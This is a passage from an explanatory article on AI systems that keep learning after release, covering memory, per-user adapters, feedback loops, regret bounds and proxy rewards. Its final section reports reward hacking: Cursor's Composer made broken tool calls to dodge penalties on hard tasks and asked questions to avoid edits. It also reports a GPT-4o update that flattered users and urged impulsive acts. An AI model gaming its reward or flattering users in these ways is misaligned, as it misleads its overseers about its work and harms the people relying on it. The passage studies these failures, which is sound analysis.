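If the firm pools the counts of 100 such users, one person's unusual habits have less effect. Adding one person's ten corrections to a record of 10,000 legitimate messages lowers the score for a message with both words only from 50% to 49%. If all 100 users make ten corrections each for the newsletter, the score falls to 17% for everyone, including a new employee who has never received it. Pooling therefore also applies common habits to people who don't share them.

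### Feeds and keyboards

Recommendation feeds learn from far more corrections than a spam filter does, though users rarely think of their clicks as corrections. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described one method in a 2022 paper on Monolith, a recommendation system that trains while it serves users. The model predicts how likely a person is to respond to an item, such as by clicking on it. It represents each user and each item as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts like the model's other weights.

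When the feed shows an item, the software logs the information behind its prediction. The user's response may arrive much later, so a joiner program matches it to the right log entry. The matched pair is a training example, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to what the user did. The training servers then copy the changes to the servers that produce the feed. Copying the whole model every few minutes would take too much capacity, so Monolith sends only the recently changed embeddings at short intervals and updates the rest of the network less often.

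A single click can therefore cause both kinds of adaptation. It changes the user's embedding, which affects that person's feed, and the item's embedding, which affects how often the system shows that item to everyone else.

Phone keyboards can learn from what their users type without sending the text to a server. Google has trained word prediction in its Gboard keyboard this way, using a method called federated learning. The server sends the current model to a sample of phones, usually while they are idle and charging. Each phone trains its copy on the owner's typing and sends back only the change in the model's weights. The server averages these changes, giving more influence to phones with more examples, and applies the average to the shared model.

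Suppose one phone has 300 examples and would raise a certain weight by 0.04, and another has 100 examples and would lower it by 0.08. The weighted average is

(300 × 0.04 − 100 × 0.08) / 400 = 0.01

so the shared weight rises by 0.01, even though the second phone's owner types in a way that calls for a lower value. Federated learning reduces what the company sees of each person's text, but it is still shared adaptation.

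### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, does something similar with Composer, a language model that writes and edits code at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains the model on the responses of people using it at work. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model using a reward, a number that rates how good an output was. Coding models usually train in simulated projects, which can closely reproduce the computer but not the person giving the instructions. Training on real use avoids that problem. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its code-completion feature.

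Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' responses into reward signals and calculates how to adjust all the weights. Engineers then run the new checkpoint through several sets of tests, including the company's CursorBench, to look for significant losses in performance. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

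The speed helps because the training data then comes from the same, or nearly the same, version of the model that the company is adjusting. Data from an older version would partly reflect faults that the current one no longer has. Jackson and colleagues write that even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and it takes large batches to see progress.

To measure the result, Cursor ran an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of a product over the same period. It reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

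| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. If the figures are relative changes and 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, the share would have dropped to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the margin of error or the number of training cycles between the versions. The test suggests that the method works, but we cannot estimate the effect of one five-hour cycle from it. Cursor also had to repair its reward rules after the model learned to exploit them.

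When a programmer rejects one of Composer's edits, the rejection joins a batch with many others, and any effect arrives in a later checkpoint for everyone who uses that version. Between releases, the model stays fixed and is the same for all of them. Jackson and colleagues say they are also exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work, which would fall between shared and per-user adaptation.

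### What assistants remember

General-purpose assistants adapt to individual users mainly by storing text. Their software saves notes or past conversations and later puts some of that material into the context window, without changing the model's weights.

At first, users largely decided what the software kept. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The saved notes went out of date, so ChatGPT could treat a user as still visiting Singapore after the trip had ended. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar feature that lets users type facts, such as that they don't own a car, into a settings page or ask Gemini to save them during a chat.

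Software now writes many of the notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from a user's past chats. The 2026 version also revises them as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip. Anthropic's Claude used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours. Claude now saves individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these as short files that users can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health or religion.

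Assistants can also draw on information that was never written for them. With the user's permission, Gemini can search Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services. The new version of Siri, which Apple (2026) announced in June, can find information in a user's messages, emails and photos. According to 9to5Mac (2026), it does so partly through Spotlight's semantic index, which helps it find items by meaning as well as by exact words. Kumari's *AI memory explained* reports Apple's claim that the device handles requests itself where possible, and that Apple's servers do not keep the data from requests that need a larger model. Such an assistant's answers can change when new mail arrives, even if the assistant has written no notes.

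The stored material affects a reply only if it gets back into the context window. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google does this. Gemini 3 has a context window of a million tokens, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent emails for the booking and may also look for past restaurant reservations. The software then selects and condenses the relevant pieces and places them in the window, which Google calls context packing. The model processes them like any other text.

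Claude uses a similar method, retrieval-augmented generation, to search past chats, and shows the search as a separate step on screen. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for personal context only when that context is likely to improve the reply. In one example, a user asks what equipment is needed for automatic flash control in underwater photography. ChatGPT gives a general list of compatible parts without memory, but with memory it identifies the user's camera, housing and flashes from earlier chats and recommends a specific trigger.

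Retrieval also adds errors. Venkatachary lists several known problems with Gemini. It may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or infer that the user likes heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets that were a gift. It may also fail to apply a correction, recommending another steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Correcting a spam filter changes its counts directly, but a note in a memory store has an effect only if the software retrieves it and the model acts on it.

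Users can inspect and delete much of this material, but not always all of it. OpenAI says the summary ChatGPT shows may omit details, and the list of sources under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first appeared and any file or connected app that contains it. Anthropic warns that deleting a conversation no longer deletes the memories Claude saved from it, so users have to delete those separately. In its older system, deleting a conversation also removed its information from the summary.

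### Separate weights for each user

Researchers are also trying to store what a system learns about one person in weights. Giving every user a full copy of a large model would be impractical, since even a model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 gigabytes at the usual precision. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less storage because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For example, if one layer contains a 4,000 × 4,000 grid of 16 million weights, LoRA can represent a correction to it as the product of two thin grids, one 4,000 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,000. Together they have 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. A server can load the shared model once and add the adapter of whichever user is making a request.

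Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user an adapter and update it as new writing arrives. Much of what a person writes is a poor guide to lasting preferences, so the method first scores each piece of text. Let p_base be the average probability per token that the shared model gives to the text, and p_adapted the same figure with the user's current adapter. With the setting used in the experiments, the score is

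S = −ln(p_adapted / p_base) + ln(p_base)

The first part is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the shared model does, which suggests that the user's writing has changed. The second part penalises text to which the shared model gives a very low probability, since it may be gibberish. If p_base is 30% and p_adapted is 20%, the score is 0.405 − 1.204, or about −0.80. If p_adapted is already 45%, the score drops to −1.61. A garbled message with a p_base of 1% and a p_adapted of 0.5% scores −3.91, even though the adapter predicts it worse than the shared model does.

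The method trains the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores. It also stores up to 50 texts that the adapter still predicts poorly after the update. When the user makes a request, the software searches these stored texts for relevant ones. If it finds any, it runs the model both with and without them and averages the two sets of token probabilities.

Kim and Kim tested the method on paper abstracts and Amazon reviews, using a model with 4 billion parameters and 100 users for each task. They divided each person's writing into five successive periods, updated the adapter after each one and compared the model's output with what the person had written. Their measures included ROUGE-1, which is based on the words the two texts share, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

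| Version | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-L | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model only | 0.301 | 0.147 | 0.302 | 0.125 |
| With adapter | 0.324 | 0.155 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| Full method | 0.350 | 0.190 | 0.326 | 0.142 |

The adapter accounts for nearly half of the improvement in ROUGE-1, while the stored texts account for most of the ROUGE-L gain on abstracts and all of it on reviews. When Kim and Kim trained the adapter on everything a person had written, the ROUGE-1 score for abstracts was 0.300, no better than without personalisation. A standard version of retrieval without an adapter lowered the score for reviews from 0.302 to 0.276. The experiment used recorded histories and measured overlap in wording, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the personalised text.

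In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a method for models to update themselves, though not specifically for individual users. Given a new passage, the model writes its own training examples, such as facts that follow from the passage, and then trains on them. The researchers reward it for examples that improve its later answers. On questions about passages no longer in the context window, the model's accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone.

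Researchers at Google are changing the structure of the network instead. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Titans, a design that adds a small memory network to a frozen main model. The memory network adjusts its weights during use whenever the input is surprising. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, treats a model as a set of connected learning processes that run at different speeds. Some weights change often to take in new information, while others change slowly to preserve older knowledge. Such designs are meant to reduce forgetting, the main technical obstacle to frequent updates.

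### What the leading assistants do in late 2026

The companies' descriptions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Siri cited above mention stored notes, searches of past chats and access to personal data, but not weights that change automatically for each user. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as already in wide use, but changes to weights after deployment as a subject of research. Companies do not disclose everything about how they run their models, so this does not prove that no assistant changes its weights for each user.

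Businesses can customize a model's weights. For example, Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers fine-tune Gemini with LoRA, according to Transformer. But the customer chooses the data and starts the training, so the model does not adapt by itself.

Conversations can still change the weights of later models. OpenAI says it may train on personal users' chats and remembered information if they leave the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. Venkatachary says that Google trains Gemini on prompts and replies, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to answer those prompts, but not directly on a person's Gmail inbox or photo library. A detail from someone's email could therefore enter the training data indirectly. Any effect would come with a new version of the model, perhaps months later, and would be shared by all its users.

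These features are often on by default, so many people use an adaptive assistant without having chosen one. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that Gemini's use of past chats would also be on unless the user disabled it. Gemini's access to Gmail and other connected apps is off by default.

### Does memory count as learning?

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford researcher Fazl Barez argues that a chatbot that recalls a user's name is only looking up information. By his definition, continual learning changes the network's weights. He bases the distinction on how people can repair a mistake. If a harmful document influences the replies, someone can delete it, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from the weights.

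Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as continual learning because it makes later behaviour depend on earlier use. If a stored note changes the distribution of answers to a question, results from tests run before the note was stored may no longer describe the system. Barez co-wrote the paper, which cites his post. The two definitions serve different purposes, and a person can use both without contradiction.

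Tom Mitchell defines learning as performance that improves with experience. His definition also favours the broader use of the term, because it does not specify where the program stores what it gained. If ChatGPT gives better travel advice because it has notes from last month's chats, it has learned in Mitchell's sense. A note that made its advice worse would change its behaviour but would not count as learning.

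It is harder to say whether stored text can do everything that a change in weights can. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a language model with 8 billion parameters. In one experiment the model practised using software tools, then answering questions about finance, then answering questions about biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the system prompt after each round of practice, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. SDFT, a method that trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.

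The result suggests that training the weights works better for building up skills over time, but it is weak evidence about the memory in commercial assistants. GEPA revises one set of instructions, so new advice can displace the old, whereas ChatGPT and Claude can keep notes on both finance and biology. In another experiment, where the model took a series of actions in the same software environment, a growing file of written advice and training the weights each improved on the unaided model at every task length.

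The broad definition is better for deciding when to test a system again, since a new note can change a reply just as a new weight can. Barez's distinction matters when something has gone wrong. An engineer can delete a bad note and ask the same question again, but will probably have to go back to an earlier checkpoint to remove bad behavior learned in the weights, losing whatever else the model has learned since.

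## Why is a system that keeps learning harder to predict than a frozen one?

A test of a frozen system stays informative after release because every user gets the program the company tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this is no longer true once a system learns from each of its users.

### Copies that drift apart

Suppose every employee of the small firm starts with an identical copy of the spam filter, and each copy learns only from its owner's corrections. After one employee has moved the ten newsletters out of spam, "Are you free for a meeting on Tuesday?" gets a spam score of 17% in that person's copy and still 50% in a colleague's. Neither copy is faulty, but a tester who examined the filter only before release doesn't know how either behaves now.

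When a program learns by gradient descent, its state depends on the order of its examples as well as their content, whereas a filter that only counts words ends up in the same state whatever the order of the corrections. Suppose the publisher's reading-time program, with w at 3 and a step size of 0.1, receives two one-page documents, one that took its reader 2 minutes and one that took 6. If the 2-minute document comes first, w moves to 2.8 and then to 3.44. In the reverse order, it moves to 3.6 and then to 3.28. An engineer therefore needs the whole history in sequence to work out the program's current state, and thirty documents can arrive in more than 10³² different orders.

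Testing every copy quickly becomes impractical. If each copy needs 3,000 clean trials under the rule of three, 1,000 personal copies would need 3 million, and the firm would have to start again after the next corrections. If all users share one adapting system, the firm has only one version to test at a time, but that version still changes. The abstract of a 2025 keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, says that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model.

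### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that keeps learning is harder to predict when its outputs change the data it later learns from, which is called a feedback loop. The reading-time program doesn't have this problem because it doesn't affect how fast people read. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They call predictions that influence the outcome in this way performative.

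They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the bank acts on that model. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model brought about:

θ_new = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_old)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model.

The simplest case has one parameter. Let θ be the bank's forecast of its default rate, in percent, and suppose the actual rate is a + bθ. Here a is the rate if the bank forecasts no defaults at all, and b is the number of percentage points that each forecast point adds through higher interest. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average outcome, so each retraining replaces θ with a + bθ. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the forecasts are

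0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … approaching 2

Each round halves the distance to 2. With b = 1.2 they are

0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, … without limit

After ten rounds the forecast reaches 26%, and it keeps rising until something outside the formula stops it, such as the bank ceasing to lend.

In general, the stable value is a / (1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. The forecasts settle if b lies between −1 and 1. A negative b means that a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there. With a = 1 and b = −1, a forecast that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

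For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. For the loss function, γ is the least it curves upward as the parameters change, and β is the most its slope can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. For squared error in the bank's case, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition again requires b to be between −1 and 1. When the condition holds, repeated retraining gradually erases the differences between any two versions of the model. Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples in which retraining never settles because one of the assumptions fails.

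The bank usually doesn't know ε in advance and may not be able to work it out from early results. With a = 1 and b = 0.95, the first four forecasts are 0, 1, 1.95 and 2.85, and the series settles at 20. With b = 1.05, they are 0, 1, 2.05 and 3.15, and the series grows without limit. Ordinary year-to-year variation in defaults could easily hide a difference this small.

Perdomo and colleagues repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model using data on about 18,000 people. The original data were real, but the study simulated applicants changing three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and failed to settle when they could change a lot. A slower method, which took a single gradient step per round, also settled when applicants could change little, even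 though none of the settings tested met the condition that guarantees settling.

The proof also requires a loss with one bowl-shaped minimum, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't have that shape as a function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. This is closer to how people react. A borrower, for example, responds to the interest rate and never sees the weights.

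Even a loop that settles can do harm that an accuracy test will miss. The bank's 2% forecast matches its default rate exactly, but half of those defaults happen only because the bank raised its interest rates in response to the forecast.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should go. Officers record the crimes they find, mostly in the places the software sent them, and those records go into the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. The model has one officer and two areas, A (red) and B (black). Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

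If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols in this model is still random, rather than even as one would hope. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, from nearly all patrols in A to nearly all in B. Two cities with the same software, starting records and crime rates could end up with opposite patterns of policing because of a few early draws.

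If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is easy to predict but out of proportion to the crime in each area. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When the urn is evenly divided, B receives 52.4% of the new balls, so its share slowly rises. Once B has 60% of the balls, it receives 62.3% of the new ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100%, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52%.

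Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using historical police records and estimates of drug use from public health data. An allocation that matched the estimates would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the urn model moved toward sending all patrols there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which in the model don't depend on where officers are, reduced the error but did not remove it. They also simulated one year 300 times with an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system, and the share of patrols in each area varied widely from run to run.

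A fairly simple filter can correct the distortion by discarding more of the records from places where officers are sent more often. If the software sends officers to A 90% of the time, it should discard 90% of the crime records they collect there and 10% of those from B. With this filter, the urn model converged to the right proportions, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. The correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail otherwise. The study shows what this kind of learning does under stated assumptions, and does not measure what happened in any city.

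A spam filter can have the same problem if its owner never opens the spam folder. The filter then receives no corrections for the legitimate messages it blocks, so its record shows none of these mistakes.

### Small differences and several end states

A company could try to predict an adaptive assistant by running many copies with simulated users and recording how each one develops. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend such trials but describe two obstacles that could make the results misleading.

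One reason is extreme sensitivity to small differences in experience. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny difference grows exponentially. Suppose the difference between two copies of an assistant doubles with every session. If they start one part in a million apart, they will differ completely after about 20 sessions, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten sessions. In an assistant with memory, one unusual word might lead it to retrieve a different note, which changes its reply, the user's next message and whatever the assistant stores afterwards. Random variation in the replies doesn't rule out this growth, and users' reactions may dampen or amplify it.

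The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, known as attractors, and the trials may reveal only one. Imagine an assistant that chooses between brief and detailed replies by retrieving three of last month's conversations at random and copying the style of the majority. If a share x of last month's replies were brief, the chance that at least two of the three are brief is

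3x² − 2x³

A user who starts with 55% brief replies gets 57% the next month, then 61%, then 66%, and eventually only brief replies. A user who starts with 45% gets 43%, then 39%, then 34%, and eventually only detailed ones. If the company tested the assistant only on simulated users who started above 50%, it would conclude that the assistant always becomes brief.

Chaos and multiple attractors are both easier to detect than to rule out. One pair of nearly identical copies of a system that diverge exponentially is evidence of chaos, and one run that ends somewhere new reveals another attractor. But no number of runs that show neither proves that every other history would turn out the same way.

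Pacchiardi and colleagues base their case for both obstacles on analogies with physical systems and simpler networks. They consider it plausible that current assistants behave in these ways, but they present no measurements from deployed products and say experiments must determine how common and severe the problems are. Some update rules have the opposite effect and shrink differences over time. In the bank's loop with b = 0.5, two forecasts that start one point apart are half a point apart after one retraining and an eighth of a point apart after three.

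### What a regret bound promises

The theory of online learning offers guarantees for programs that never stop updating. In each round the program chooses a setting, such as a value of w, and then finds out how much loss that choice caused. Its regret after T rounds is

regret = total loss of the program − total loss of the best fixed setting

where the best fixed setting is the one that would have had the lowest total loss in hindsight. If the program's losses over a year add up to 120 and the best fixed setting would have lost 100, its regret is 20.

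Zinkevich proved in 2003 that online gradient descent, which takes one gradient step after each round, has limited regret. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) restates the theorem, which assumes convex losses, and notes that the algorithm can run without knowing the constants in the bound. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) gives the size of the bound, up to a constant factor, as

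G × D × √T

where D is the greatest distance between two permitted settings and G is the steepest slope of the loss in any round. If G and D are both 1 and we ignore the constant, regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. Average regret per round therefore falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and in the long run the program does about as well as the best fixed setting. The guarantee doesn't require the data to follow any stable pattern, which makes it remarkably strong.

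The regret bound covers only the average, however. Suppose the worst possible loss in a round is 1, representing a vehicle crash. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds would allow 100 more crashes than the best fixed setting would have had. The bound for a million rounds would allow 1,000 more, which is a lower rate but ten times as many extra crashes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that the usual goal of driving average regret to zero assumes that no mistake is irreparable. Many of the algorithms essentially try every possible behaviour to see what works, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

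Plaut and colleagues propose scoring each round by the probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplying the scores. A system that is 99.99% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe. They prove that, in the worst case, a program that rarely consults a human mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, a program can approach the mentor's level of safety while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar approach, in which the program acts alone only in situations close to those it has already asked about.

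Average results can also hide large differences between runs. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) study programs that repeatedly choose among several options and receive only the result of the one they chose. They prove that algorithms with the lowest possible average regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) must have a heavy-tailed distribution of regret, so very bad runs are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. If the real problem differs even slightly from the designer's assumptions, regret can grow much faster than the standard theory predicts. Exploring the alternatives more makes disastrous runs less likely but somewhat worsens average performance.

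Regret also doesn't account for feedback loops. As Plaut and colleagues explain, the standard definition compares the program with the best alternative on the same sequence of inputs, even if the program's own actions influenced those inputs. Once the bank's forecast has settled at 2%, it adds almost no further regret, because no other fixed forecast would have fitted the same defaults better. The definition doesn't reflect the fact that a lower forecast would have prevented some of those defaults.

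### Frozen systems in a changing world

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed reinforcement-learning systems should never stop learning, because a frozen one becomes outdated as the world changes. They identify four sources of change after release: the system's own actions, outside events, new goals and situations that never came up in training. A frozen system will either degrade or need people to step in. Both carry risks, so they conclude that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative".

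Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a joint that gradually rusts. A program has to swing the rod upright and keep it there, which takes more force as friction builds up. One version of the program kept learning throughout a run of 250,000 steps. They also saved a checkpoint every 30,000 steps and ran each one without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later checkpoints did as well as the version that kept learning. On the rusting one, the frozen checkpoints got worse, and the same trend appeared across 30 runs.

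In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers, and reported more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. After a similar change, Cursor's Tab feature reportedly showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

There is good evidence that continued learning can improve average performance, but much less evidence about its safety, because revenue and acceptance rates don't measure rare, serious failures. The pendulum program received an accurate reward at every step, and a fall did no lasting damage. Lyft ran extensive experiments before the worldwide launch, alternating between the old and new systems, and its engineers wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy reward signal, and they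 warn that a failing sensor could corrupt what a system learns. They also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the system behaves unexpectedly.

Periodic retraining is a middle option between freezing a system and letting it learn continuously. Behdin and colleagues object that performance drops between updates and that people have to decide when to retrain. But the gap between updates makes the system easier to predict, because each version stays the same long enough to test.

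Whether learning or freezing is safer also depends on whether the change comes from outside or from the forecasts themselves. Suppose a recession raises a in the bank's formula from 1 to 3, while b stays at 0.5. If the forecast is frozen at 2%, the default rate rises to 4% and the bank loses money unexpectedly. Retraining eventually makes the forecast accurate again at 6%, but the higher interest rates push another 2% of borrowers into default. If instead a stays at 1 and b is 1.2, a forecast frozen at 1% is wrong by the same 1.2 points every year, while retraining raises both the forecast and the defaults without limit.

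## What does a system learn when it is rewarded for pleasing its users?

A system that learns from its users has to score each thing it does using only what the software records. A video feed records clicks and viewing time. A chatbot records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a code editor records whether the programmer kept an edit. These measures are proxies for how well the software served the person, which it can't observe.

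### Why training widens the gap

A sensible proxy usually agrees with the goal it stands for. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of a chatbot's accurate replies and 30% of its inaccurate ones. The company compares the ratings with experts' judgements, finds that they mostly agree and starts training on the ratings. But one reply in 100 is both inaccurate and flattering, and users approve of 70% of those, which are too rare to affect the company's comparison. Training makes the best-rated kind of reply more common, so after enough rounds the flattering errors can become the norm while the average rating keeps rising.

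Smitha Milli and colleagues found such a gap on Twitter in early 2023. Twitter's ranking, built to increase engagement, showed people more angry posts and more hostility toward political opponents than a chronological feed did. Users said they did not prefer the political posts it selected.

Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor mention a model that splits code into artificially small functions because the reward includes a measure of complexity. They also describe two cases from Composer, the coding model that Cursor retrains every few hours on its users' responses.

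### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer carries out requests by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training process originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. An honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Failed attempts make the model less likely to attempt such tasks, but no example makes it less likely to break the call, so broken calls become more and more common. On an easy task with an 80% success rate, an honest attempt averages +0.6, which is better than breaking the call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this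 example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for an honest attempt at the hard task.

The other case was harder to recognise. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so the model could not lose points for code it hadn't written, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor could not simply penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

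Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from a live product, since the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. They argue that it is also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and soon object, so each attempt helps the company find the flaw.

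This argument depends on users noticing the problem. A programmer will quickly notice an assistant that keeps asking questions and writes no code, but if the assistant writes code that works today and fails next month, the programmer keeps the edit and the model gets its reward. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with faults that appear by the time the task is finished, but not with later ones.

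### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users are even less likely to object when the system's fault is agreeing with them. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

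OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

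A small example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w, the weight on the ratings, is below one third. A change that moves 20% of the weight to the ratings leaves it ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68.

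OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. The A/B test used the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that the signal had encouraged.

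By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This partly supports Cursor's argument, because real use exposed the problem within days, but by then the update had reached all users. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

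### How much do people reward agreement?

OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies. To find out how often, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. They used a language model to rate how much each reply agreed with the user's claim, then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable reply.

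People showed a weak preference for agreeable replies. In HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements by crowdworkers, they preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 percentage points there, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

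The results varied more when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether ratings encourage flattery therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so they can't say how much sycophancy a given gap would produce.

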